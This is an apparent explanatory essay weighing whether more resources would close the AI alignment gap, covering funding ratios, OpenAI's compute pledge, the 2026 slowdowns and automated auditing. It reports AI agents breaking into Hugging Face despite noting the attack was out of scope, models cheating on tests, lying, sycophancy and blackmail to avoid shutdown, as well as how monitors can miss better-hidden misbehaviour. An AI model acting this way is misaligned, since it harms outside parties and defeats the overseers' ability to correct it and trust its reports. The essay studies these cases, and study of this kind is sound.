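# Would more safety research close the gap between AI capabilities and AI alignment?

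## What the gap is and the two explanations for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and software agents get most of their abilities through training, in which developers adjust a very large mathematical model until its outputs score well on examples and tests. Within a few years, training has made these systems far better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Whether they use those abilities as their developers and users intend is a separate question, studied by the field of AI alignment. Many researchers think this field is falling behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that capabilities, deployment and revenues are "rising faster than our ability to measure and manage risks".

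One explanation for the gap is that societies have put far more money and talent into making AI capable than into making it do what people intend, and that a change of priorities would fix this. The other is that alignment is inherently harder and would trail even with equal funding. People who hold the first view will ask for grants, researchers and computing power, while people who hold the second may think these would achieve little unless capability work also slows down.

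### Capability, alignment and safety research

A system's *capability* is what it can do when someone directs it at a task. Its *alignment* is how reliably it pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody checks. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan for a café and asks whether the numbers work. The rent exceeds anything the café could earn, and the chatbot would point this out if she said the plan was a stranger's. Because the plan is hers and she sounds excited, it congratulates her, even though it can do the arithmetic and she wanted an honest check. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, and the *Singapore Consensus* lists it among its priorities for consumer protection.

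*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, called it a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was otherwise impossible, other agents were attacking too, and they should continue. The agents were able to carry out the attack and had recognized that nobody intended it.

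Some people use the word "alignment" differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a common usage on which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, so aligning it means making it better at its tasks. A translation program that made fewer mistakes would then be better aligned, and there would hardly be a gap to explain. Großmann worries that because nobody can observe an intention directly and people can reconstruct it afterwards, almost any bad result can be called "unintended". He proposes judging a system against a target that people set beforehand. By that standard, an aligned system can still cause an accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do no harm.

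*Safety research* is broader than alignment research, which is one part of it. It includes all work meant to make AI systems less dangerous, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, monitoring models after release, and preparing society for failures. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides alignment research into developing new training methods and checking whether they worked. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, as safety research even though it also makes the product more valuable. Any figure for "safety spending" depends on whether it includes such work.

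### Three different gaps

People who say that alignment lags behind capabilities may mean any of three things. One is the *resource gap*, the difference in the money, people and computing power that go to each. Another is that capabilities are improving faster than alignment. The third is the *sufficiency gap*, the difference between how well systems are aligned and how well they need to be, given what they can do.

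These can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical company sells an AI assistant that drafts emails in its first year, and a person reads them before sending. By the third year, the assistant handles payments for a bank, and nobody reviews them.

| Invented figures | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on capabilities | $100 million | $100 million |
| Spending on alignment | $5 million | $50 million |
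| Longest task the assistant completes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Serious misbehaviour | 1 task in 1,000 | 1 task in 10,000 |
| Misbehaviour the customer can tolerate | 1 task in 100 | 1 task in 1,000,000 |

The resource gap has shrunk from 20 to 1 to 2 to 1. Alignment has improved tenfold and capability, by this measure, only fourfold, so alignment seems to be improving faster. Yet the assistant has gone from ten times better than its job required to a hundred times worse, because the company moved it to work where mistakes do far more damage. Conversely, a company might spend more and more on capabilities, happen to find one cheap training fix, and close the sufficiency gap while the resource gap grows.

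Comparisons of rates are the shakiest of the three. Hours of work and rates of misbehaviour have no common unit, so "twice as fast" means nothing definite until somebody chooses the measures. For safety, the sufficiency gap is what counts, and its size today is a poor guide to its size later. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, illustrates this. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and remains very worried. A person can still read a record of what a current model did and judge it. With a system smarter than its overseers, nobody would have a reliable verdict to train against. (He wrote this well before the Hugging Face break-in, which makes the first half of his judgement look somewhat generous.)

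### The priorities view

Spelled out, the *priorities view* is an argument with four premises:

1. Alignment gets a small share of the money, researchers and computing power that go into AI.
2. That share is a choice, and companies, governments and donors could choose differently.
3. Alignment progress responds to resources: more of them would bring more of it.
4. The response would be large enough to bring alignment up to the level that capable systems require, and it would come early enough to prevent irreversible harm.
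5. Therefore a society that committed the resources would close the gap.

The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argues that too few people work on alignment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.) It compares some 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in capabilities research, and calls alignment "a solvable problem, if we get our act together". The head count is evidence that the field is small, but the argument also needs evidence that a larger field would succeed.

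The *elasticity* of alignment progress, to borrow a term from economics, is the percentage by which progress rises when resources rise by one percent. More resources bring more progress if the elasticity is above zero, but the fourth premise requires it to be well above zero. The invented bank assistant was a hundred times too unreliable. If progress means cutting the rate of misbehaviour, the company would need a hundred times the resources to fix it at an elasticity of one, and ten thousand times at an elasticity of one half.

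A society might also commit resources other than money. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that over £27 million was available through the Alignment Project, an international fund under the government's AI Security Institute, and that the first grants would go to 60 projects in eight countries. The project also offers computing power and mentoring, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Researchers may also need access to the most advanced models. Anthropic argues that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the most serious problems may not appear in weaker ones.

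Delay is another kind of commitment. Fist, Khan and colleagues discuss "pacing" AI development in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In their version, a government would define thresholds at which AI systems' automation of AI research becomes dangerous. Past a threshold, the government would give companies reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. They are not certain that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. But delay, unlike a grant, holds down the standard that alignment must meet while the research goes on. A priorities view that includes delay is therefore much easier to defend than one that consists of grants alone.

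Closing some of the sufficiency gap may not require new research. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but the incentive to use them was missing.

### The structural view

The *structural view* can accept that alignment gets little and that society could give it more. Its own argument runs:

1. Capability research succeeds when a system does something. Alignment research succeeds only if a system does not misbehave, including in situations that nobody has tested.
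2. Training rewards competence directly, but it reaches a system's aims only through behaviour that people can observe and judge.
3. Some of the research takes *serial time*, calendar time in which one step has to wait for the result of another, or depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.
4. At some point comes a *first critical try*, the first deployment of a system so capable that nobody could correct a failure of alignment afterwards.
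5. More resources do not remove these conditions.
6. Therefore equal resources would not bring equal progress, and the sufficiency gap would outlast the resource gap.

The points about testing and training are arguments against the claim that more resources lead to more progress. A laboratory can run another million tests and still know little about a situation that none of them resembles. The points about serial time and missing ideas are arguments against the claim that progress would come early enough, since doubling the number of researchers doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run. The point about the first critical try is an argument against the claim that the progress would be large enough. Engineers in other fields can repair what breaks and try again, and without that option alignment has to reach a much higher standard in advance.

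*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the point about testing most sharply when it says that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment must demonstrate "what a system cannot be made to do". The 0.1% of cases a system fails on a test are then more informative than its 99.9% score. The paper compares alignment with safety-critical engineering, which slightly supports the view that more research would close the gap. Aircraft makers also have to show that something will not happen, and they have become good at it through decades of expensive work. So having to prove an absence makes alignment expensive, but showing that more spending would fail requires one of the other premises.

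### Neglected and hard at once

Few people take either extreme position. Großmann comes close to the structural extreme. He argues that nobody can define alignment well or guarantee it in general, and that even perfect alignment would leave serious social harms, but he accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* takes a middle position, reporting that parts of alignment have proved easier than researchers feared while the hardest part remains untouched. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, tells the magazine that the field is still working "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman.

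A problem can be both neglected and hard. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about AI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he calls it "flatly false" that his pessimism rests on extreme technical difficulty. He attributes much of his pessimism to the fact that almost nobody works on the challenges he considers central. He still thinks that aiming a very capable AI at any chosen goal is a hard technical problem, harder than choosing the goal.

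Disposable Identity, a commenter on this essay, asked whether alignment would still fare so much worse than capabilities if the ratio of resources were reversed. A defender of Soares replied that a reversal would raise the odds of success "a ton", but that neglect need not be the only reason for the lag. Disposable Identity suggested that a reversal "could even be enough", and asked how much the odds would rise and what the "difficulty ratio" between the two problems was. Nobody in the exchange supplied that ratio, which is what the two views disagree about.

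In another forum exchange, under a short post by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, people disputed whether anyone can know that alignment is harder than capabilities. One commenter described the two as research programmes in a race, with capabilities the easier technical problem. "You don't know that; nobody knows that", Ngo answered. He said that a few years before flight and nuclear energy arrived, eminent scientists would have ranked all sorts of other problems as easier. A second commenter thought it "almost certainly true" that alignment is harder. Ngo asked how anyone could rule out a world in which fairly simple methods suffice. The commenter partly conceded, saying that it depended on how one makes the claim precise, but insisted that ignorance does not make the odds even, since there are more ways for the problem to be hard than easy.

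Ngo's historical argument is good evidence that experts misjudge difficulty. It doesn't show that they err in one direction, so it can't support optimism on its own, and Ngo didn't use it that way. The second commenter pointed out that solving alignment early does no harm while advancing capabilities early might, and that pushing capabilities forward is needlessly risky unless alignment is known to be the easier problem. Ngo said he wasn't disputing this. Someone can doubt that alignment is harder and still want it to come first. Ngo later asked whether anyone can draw a clear line between alignment research and capabilities research.

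### A scale of difficulty

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible", and described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, the training methods of the time are already mostly enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, people cannot control systems more capable than themselves, so such systems must not be built, and safety research serves to provide convincing evidence that they can't be controlled.

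Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the spectrum as a diagram with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is an open question in mathematics, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attaches numbers to the marks. They are very rough, and chatbots produced most of them.

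| Effort | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |

P versus NP has consumed the least work of the four and remains unsolved, so the scale measures how much work a problem takes only up to Apollo, and beyond that how little extra money and people help. The priorities view holds only if alignment lies at Apollo or below, while the strong form of the structural view places it above. The essay places alignment between the steam engine and Apollo and offers a guess that 10% to 20% of the work is done, but still expresses doubt that the rest will be finished in time. Even if alignment is only moderately difficult, extra resources might not produce results early enough.

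Low difficulty does not guarantee safety either, according to *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026). In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later builders could add brakes, but if the first crash had killed everyone, an easy engineering problem would have been a deadly one. Some readers objected that a fair reading of Olah's scale already counts the lack of second chances as difficulty, while others thought the scale measured only total effort. It is safer to read the scale as measuring effort and to treat the number of permitted failures as a separate question.

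Hubinger thinks that if alignment only requires training away misbehaviour that people can easily detect, it is about as hard as building the steam engine. He sees little evidence so far against it being as hard as the Apollo programme, and he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, finds little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is and suggests what evidence to watch for. One sign that it is hard would be deception that developers struggle to remove. Another would be persistent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task its developers meant. Remedies that keep working as models grow would suggest that alignment is easier. Anthropic cautions that such reassuring evidence could mislead, because the most pessimistic scenarios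 might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

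## How unequal the resources are, and why

The priorities view assumes that alignment gets a small share of the resources and that this share is a choice. The first assumption is almost certainly true, though the size of the share depends heavily on what people count. The evidence for the second used to be mostly promises. Better evidence came in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work and put more resources into safety.

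### What each figure counts

The most striking comparison, and also the least useful, is between the capital spending of four large technology companies and a single fund for safety research. In 2026 the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes the UK's Alignment Project as one of the largest dedicated pools of money for independent AI safety research, and puts its £27 million at about $34 million. The four companies planned to spend about 21,000 times that amount.

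Safety research may well be neglected, but that ratio can't show it because it doesn't measure the gap in resources. Capital spending is what companies pay for things that last, here largely data centres and the chips inside them, and much of this equipment will serve customers for years. Safety researchers also use such chips, so some of the $725 billion is spending on safety. The Alignment Project is a single fund, so its total leaves out whatever companies spend on their own safety teams.

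OpenAI gave $7.5 million of the fund's money, over a fifth of the total. A typical project receives between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI says its gift has no influence on which projects the fund selects, but a large part of one of the biggest pools of money for independent research still comes from a company whose products the research is partly about.

Counting papers avoids mixing buildings with research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2% of AI papers. But this count doesn't account for how much work each paper took, and it misses research that companies don't publish. Alignment is only part of safety, so its share must have been smaller.

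Head counts are more lopsided. The 2023 estimate of 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 people in capabilities research is a ratio of more than 300 to 1. That estimate is out of date, and it probably exaggerates the imbalance because it compares a narrow group of specialists with a very broad category of technical workers.

Comparing computing power within one company is fairer, because the same managers divide it among all the teams. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than they are. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. That would leave 49 to 99 times as much for everything else at OpenAI. One researcher added that most of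 the team's share was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

| Comparison | Safety or alignment | The other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, 2026 | One research fund: $34 million | Capital spending by four companies: $725 billion | About 21,000 to 1 |
| People, 2023 | 300 alignment researchers | 100,000 people in capabilities research | About 330 to 1 |
| Computing power at OpenAI, 2023 to 2024 | One alignment team: 1% to 2% | Everything else: 98% to 99% | 49 to 1, up to 99 to 1 |
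| AI papers, 2024 estimate | Safety: 2% | All other papers: 98% | 49 to 1 |

Even the OpenAI ratio needs correcting before we can use it to compare alignment research with capability research. Some of the company's chips were running ChatGPT for customers, and other teams may have done alignment work too. Suppose, generously, that serving customers used half of the computing power and that other teams used another 3% of the total for alignment. Alignment would then have had about 4.5% and capability research about 45.5%, which is a ratio of about 10 to 1. Both assumptions are guesses, but only quite extreme ones would make the imbalance disappear. The first premise still holds, with a ratio more likely to be in the tens than in the thousands.

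### How much would be worth spending

A small share may be enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out the right amount to spend on reducing the chance that AI kills everyone.

Jones begins with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output by shutting down part of its economy to counter a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He also uses the value economists put on preventing one death, about $10 million in the United States. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person.

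His model turns this into a choice about how much to spend. A society divides what it produces between consumption and reducing the risk. Spending lowers the chance of catastrophe, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The society should keep spending until the last dollar buys as much value in safety as it would have bought in consumption. At that point:

*spending on safety ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life*

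Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life worth $10 million to someone who consumes $80,000 a year counts as 125 years.

Suppose the remaining risk is 1% and the effectiveness is 0.1. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 by 125 gives 0.125, so the society should spend 12.5 cents on safety for every dollar it consumes, or about 11% of everything it produces. That share drops to a little over 1% if the effectiveness is only 0.01, and to zero if spending has no effect.

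Nobody knows the true effectiveness, so Jones runs the model with many combinations of values. In most of them, the best level of spending is at least 1% of output every year. For the United States that would be around $300 billion, almost 9,000 times the Alignment Project's total. (The comparison is fairer than the one with data centres, though Jones counts any spending that lowers the risk, and alignment research is only one way to do that.)

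This is a strong argument that societies spend too little, provided that spending works. It can't show that spending works, because effectiveness is an input to Jones's model. Someone who holds the structural view could accept his mathematics, set effectiveness close to zero and conclude that the money would be wasted, though most people on that side wouldn't go so far.

### Why the share stays small

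Reducing the risk gets so little money, despite its value, partly because the company that pays for safety gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on research that would prevent $1 billion of expected damage. Most of that damage would fall on strangers, and the company itself would lose only $50 million in sales and lawsuits. It will keep its money, even though the research would leave society as a whole $900 million better off. Economists call the damage to strangers an *externality*. Rivals can also use published safety research for free, which gives each company a reason to let another pay for it.

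Competition adds to the problem. If one developer takes three months to make its model safer and its rivals don't, customers may move to the rivals. If they all took the three months, none would fall behind, but none can count on the others to do it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute.

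Investors push in the same direction. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has to show it will earn enough to justify a valuation of $500 billion. Several senior people left over its turn towards ChatGPT, including Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy, Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, and the economist Tom Cunningham. Commercial pressure seems to squeeze work that doesn't serve the main product, whether or not that work has anything to do with safety. Members of the Superalignment team similarly believed that OpenAI was keeping its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

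Amodei (2026) thinks companies can use competition to promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". It is a sensible answer to the externality, since a company that wins good engineers through its safety work captures some of the benefit.

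But Amodei himself writes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The critic thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by using it Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If the safest practices on offer are still badly inadequate, the first race doesn't make up for the second. He also worries that people who want a job at Anthropic may name the practice because they think the company wants to hear it.

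Job instability is another obstacle, because young researchers choosing a specialty will want to know whether the job will still exist in a few years. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it and moved the roughly 25 members to other work. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company merged its safety and research teams, and Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, decided to leave. The merger might help safety researchers by bringing them closer to the people who train the models, or it might reduce their independence. People with these skills do find other jobs, as Jan Leike did at Anthropic after co-leading the Superalignment team.

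Researchers' own opinions are harder to reconcile with the priorities view. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey described the alignment problem and asked how it compared with other problems in AI. Fifty-seven percent called it harder, but respondents on the whole did not think it more valuable to work on.

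These answers can be reconciled because the value of working on a problem depends on both its importance and how much one more person can achieve. A doctoral student with four years to produce results has good reason to avoid a problem that might yield none in that time. In the same survey, 70% thought that safety research should get more priority than it does. Apparently, many researchers want more of this work done but don't consider it a better use of their own time.

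If so, the two explanations for the gap are linked, since alignment may be short of people partly because it is hard. A funder could counter this by offering long, secure positions that don't depend on quick results, which is the kind of choice the priorities view depends on. But the funder, like the researchers, would have to expect slow progress.

### The 20% promise

One company, OpenAI, did announce a large change of priorities, and what followed shows how hard such an announcement is to check. In July 2023 it pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" (compute means computing power) over the next four years to the alignment of superintelligence. According to the New Yorker, the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. The Superalignment team was to be OpenAI's main bet in basic research, and the company expected many other teams to contribute.

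Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got anything close to that. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that it received far less through the normal budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. His sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but other evidence supports them. When Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The New Yorker's four sources gave their figure of 1% to 2% about two years later.

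The wording gave OpenAI a lot of leeway. "Secured to date" limited the promise to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the company kept buying and renting more chips. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little at first and most of it in the last year.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its supply every year.

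| Year | OpenAI's total supply (invented) | Share for alignment at 20 units a year | Share for alignment at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, alignment would get about 5% of OpenAI's computing power on the generous reading of the promise and 1.3% on the other. OpenAI could therefore have kept to the wording of its promise while giving alignment far less than the fifth of its computing power that most people expected.

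On the third reading, where most of the computing power arrives in the last year, a team getting 1% or 2% might have been on schedule. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, so it never had to show whether the team was on schedule, but the defence that it was is hard to believe. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

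The team published one set of experiments, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips. Five sources thought things got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. That left the team without the one person who had enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start, in which case office politics made the outcome worse but didn't cause it.

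Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's departure by describing a different approach to safety, with much more testing of models under development and less effort on theoretical ways to make future models safe. A reasonable person could prefer this approach, but OpenAI had pledged its computing power to a different one.

The meaning of the pledge later changed. In July 2023 its purpose was to align superintelligence. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. "Safety efforts" can also include misuse filters and pre-release tests, so OpenAI could meet the new version without doing any more alignment research. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes Altman's "at least 20%" but reports it as "up to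 20%", turning a minimum into a maximum.

Leike told The New Yorker that the team, with its pledge of computing power, had been "a pretty effective retention tool". This is a problem for Amodei's Race to the Top, because recruits can see what a company announces but usually can't see how it divides up its chips. A company can therefore attract engineers with the announcement without paying for what it promised.

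### The shift of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic changed course in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI again published a figure of 20% that was easy to misread. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing power. This is on top of the computing power used by the AI activity that OpenAI monitors, and it varies a lot with the kind of work. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that the figure isn't a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers.

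The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. Anything suspicious goes to increasingly powerful AI agents, which examine it and decide what to do. OpenAI requires this monitoring for certain kinds of training and testing of its more capable models, and for all use of the model Astra.

Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of computing power and monitors 40 of them. The monitoring then takes 8 more units, or about 7% of the new total of 108. Monitoring everything would take just under 17% of the total. Either share is a lot of computing power by the standards of the Superalignment team, but most of it goes to guarding models and contributes only indirectly to learning how to build models that need less guarding.

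OpenAI also accepted delays. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, set out plans for more monitoring, more secure research environments and more alignment research. The company had paused one type of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Altman acknowledged that month that shifting focus to safety would have downsides but argued that it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

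OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) shows more clearly where the effort goes. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It says these requirements slow its releases. It has also cut its training systems off from the live internet and has its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold. The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on security and on confining its models. This is a sensible way to reduce danger, but it means a company can spend far more on safety while the resource gap between capabilities and alignment stays much the same.

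Anthropic announced on 30 November that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens had already moved, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. The company has also delayed pre-training, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

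A hundred people is four times the size of the whole Superalignment team, but Anthropic is dividing them among alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it has not said how many will go to each. If only a quarter went to alignment, they would equal one Superalignment team. Some of the work Anthropic describes has little to do with alignment. For example, it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder for hackers to steal. Other work is closer to alignment research, such as improving its training tasks and data, and checking, before adopting a new algorithm, whether it would make a model harder to monitor.

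Taking people off capability work may also slow it less than you would expect from the head count. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. If AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, moving people off that work slows a company less than it once would have.

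Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and alignment researchers can use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal use, which gives them a head start of up to two weeks. Budget figures don't include this advantage. Amodei wants a law that would make the waiting period 60 to 90 days.

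All this is good evidence for the second premise. Companies that had said competition forced their pace were able to change it within months. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to please, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News. Six weeks is a long time in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

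Amodei also writes, more generally, that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and never explains how he would find out if it were false. There is now some evidence that the risks depend on these choices, but moving staff around doesn't show how much the right choices would reduce them. Amodei has given up the simplest version of the priorities view. He wrote in September that investing in preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow capabilities growth so that prevention could keep up.

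The choice came only after a summer of break-ins, and a company that slows down alone still risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Amodei doesn't think voluntary commitments are sufficient, since one careless developer could put the public at risk even if most others were careful. The commitments of his own company, Anthropic, may support his view. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi finds that neither has fully delivered it, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. So companies do choose the share that goes to safety, but they can make that choice more easily together, or under a law, than alone.

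Anthropic's new commitments are more definite than OpenAI's 2023 promise. Anthropic has named a month for its training run and a minimum number of staff, whereas OpenAI's team never learned how to calculate its 20%. But as of early December 2026, it is too early to judge what Anthropic's extra staff will achieve, because they have had hardly any time to work and the model that should benefit does not exist yet. When it does, its behaviour will be hard to trace to any one cause, because Anthropic changed the staffing, the schedule and the training data together.

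## What directed effort has achieved so far

The staff Anthropic moved to safety work in November 2026 have hardly begun, but alignment researchers have been training models to behave better for years. Their results can test the third premise of the priorities view, that alignment progress responds to resources. When researchers could recognise and measure a failure, they often reduced it quickly and with few resources. They achieved much less on tasks that nobody knew how to grade, and their successes in 2025 didn't prevent the break-ins of 2026.

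### How automated auditing works

Nobody can tell whether models are becoming better aligned without some way of measuring it. Reading conversations one by one is slow, and a serious failure may turn up only once in thousands. Anthropic therefore relies on *automated auditing*, in which one AI model probes another for misaligned behaviour and a third grades the result. Jan Leike, who now leads the company's Alignment Science team, described the method in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. An audit goes roughly like this:

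1. A researcher gives the auditing model a scenario to explore. For example, the target model might face an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people.
2. The auditing model plays everyone and everything else in the scenario. It might write to the target as a manager, then make up the contents of an inbox when the target tries to read its email.
3. As the conversation goes on, the auditing model tries to get the target to misbehave.
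4. A judge model reads the full record and scores it.
5. The researchers repeat this with many scenarios, combine the scores, and compare the result with that of earlier models.

Leike calls the method very imperfect, but still the best measure of alignment that Anthropic has. It can be useful for comparing models even if the judge misses a lot. Suppose the judge catches half of all misbehavior. If one model misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 conversations and the next in 10, the judge will report 20 and 5. Both counts are too low, but they still show the fourfold improvement.

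Now suppose the next model still misbehaves in 40 conversations but is better at making its actions look innocent, and the judge catches only one case in eight. The judge will again report 5, although the model misbehaves as often as before. A falling score is good evidence of improvement only if the newer model's misbehavior is no harder to detect than the older one's.

### The improvements of 2025

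In early 2025 Leike was worried because developers were making much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. On some theories of how AI goes wrong, this would produce models that pursue goals of their own and hide them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 already cheated often on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of this generation would blackmail people in experiments to prevent their own shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about these concerns.

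Leike says the memo "didn't age well" because the audit scores improved over the next six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike adds that other tests and users' impressions agreed with the audits.

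The clearest success was in reducing *agentic misalignment*, meaning harmful acts by AI agents under pressure, such as blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic expanded its training with examples of good behaviour to imitate, practice situations for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. The rate of agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0" starting with Sonnet 4.5 and remained at that level when Leike wrote.

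This supports the third premise, because a particular failure nearly disappeared after somebody worked on it. It is weaker support for a large increase in spending. Leike credits one colleague, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work, so the fix depended less on a big budget than on someone deciding to attempt it. Leike also warns that it is just as easy to make behaviour worse, and that Anthropic could quite easily make an evil version of Claude with the same abilities.

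### Whether the models had recognised the tests

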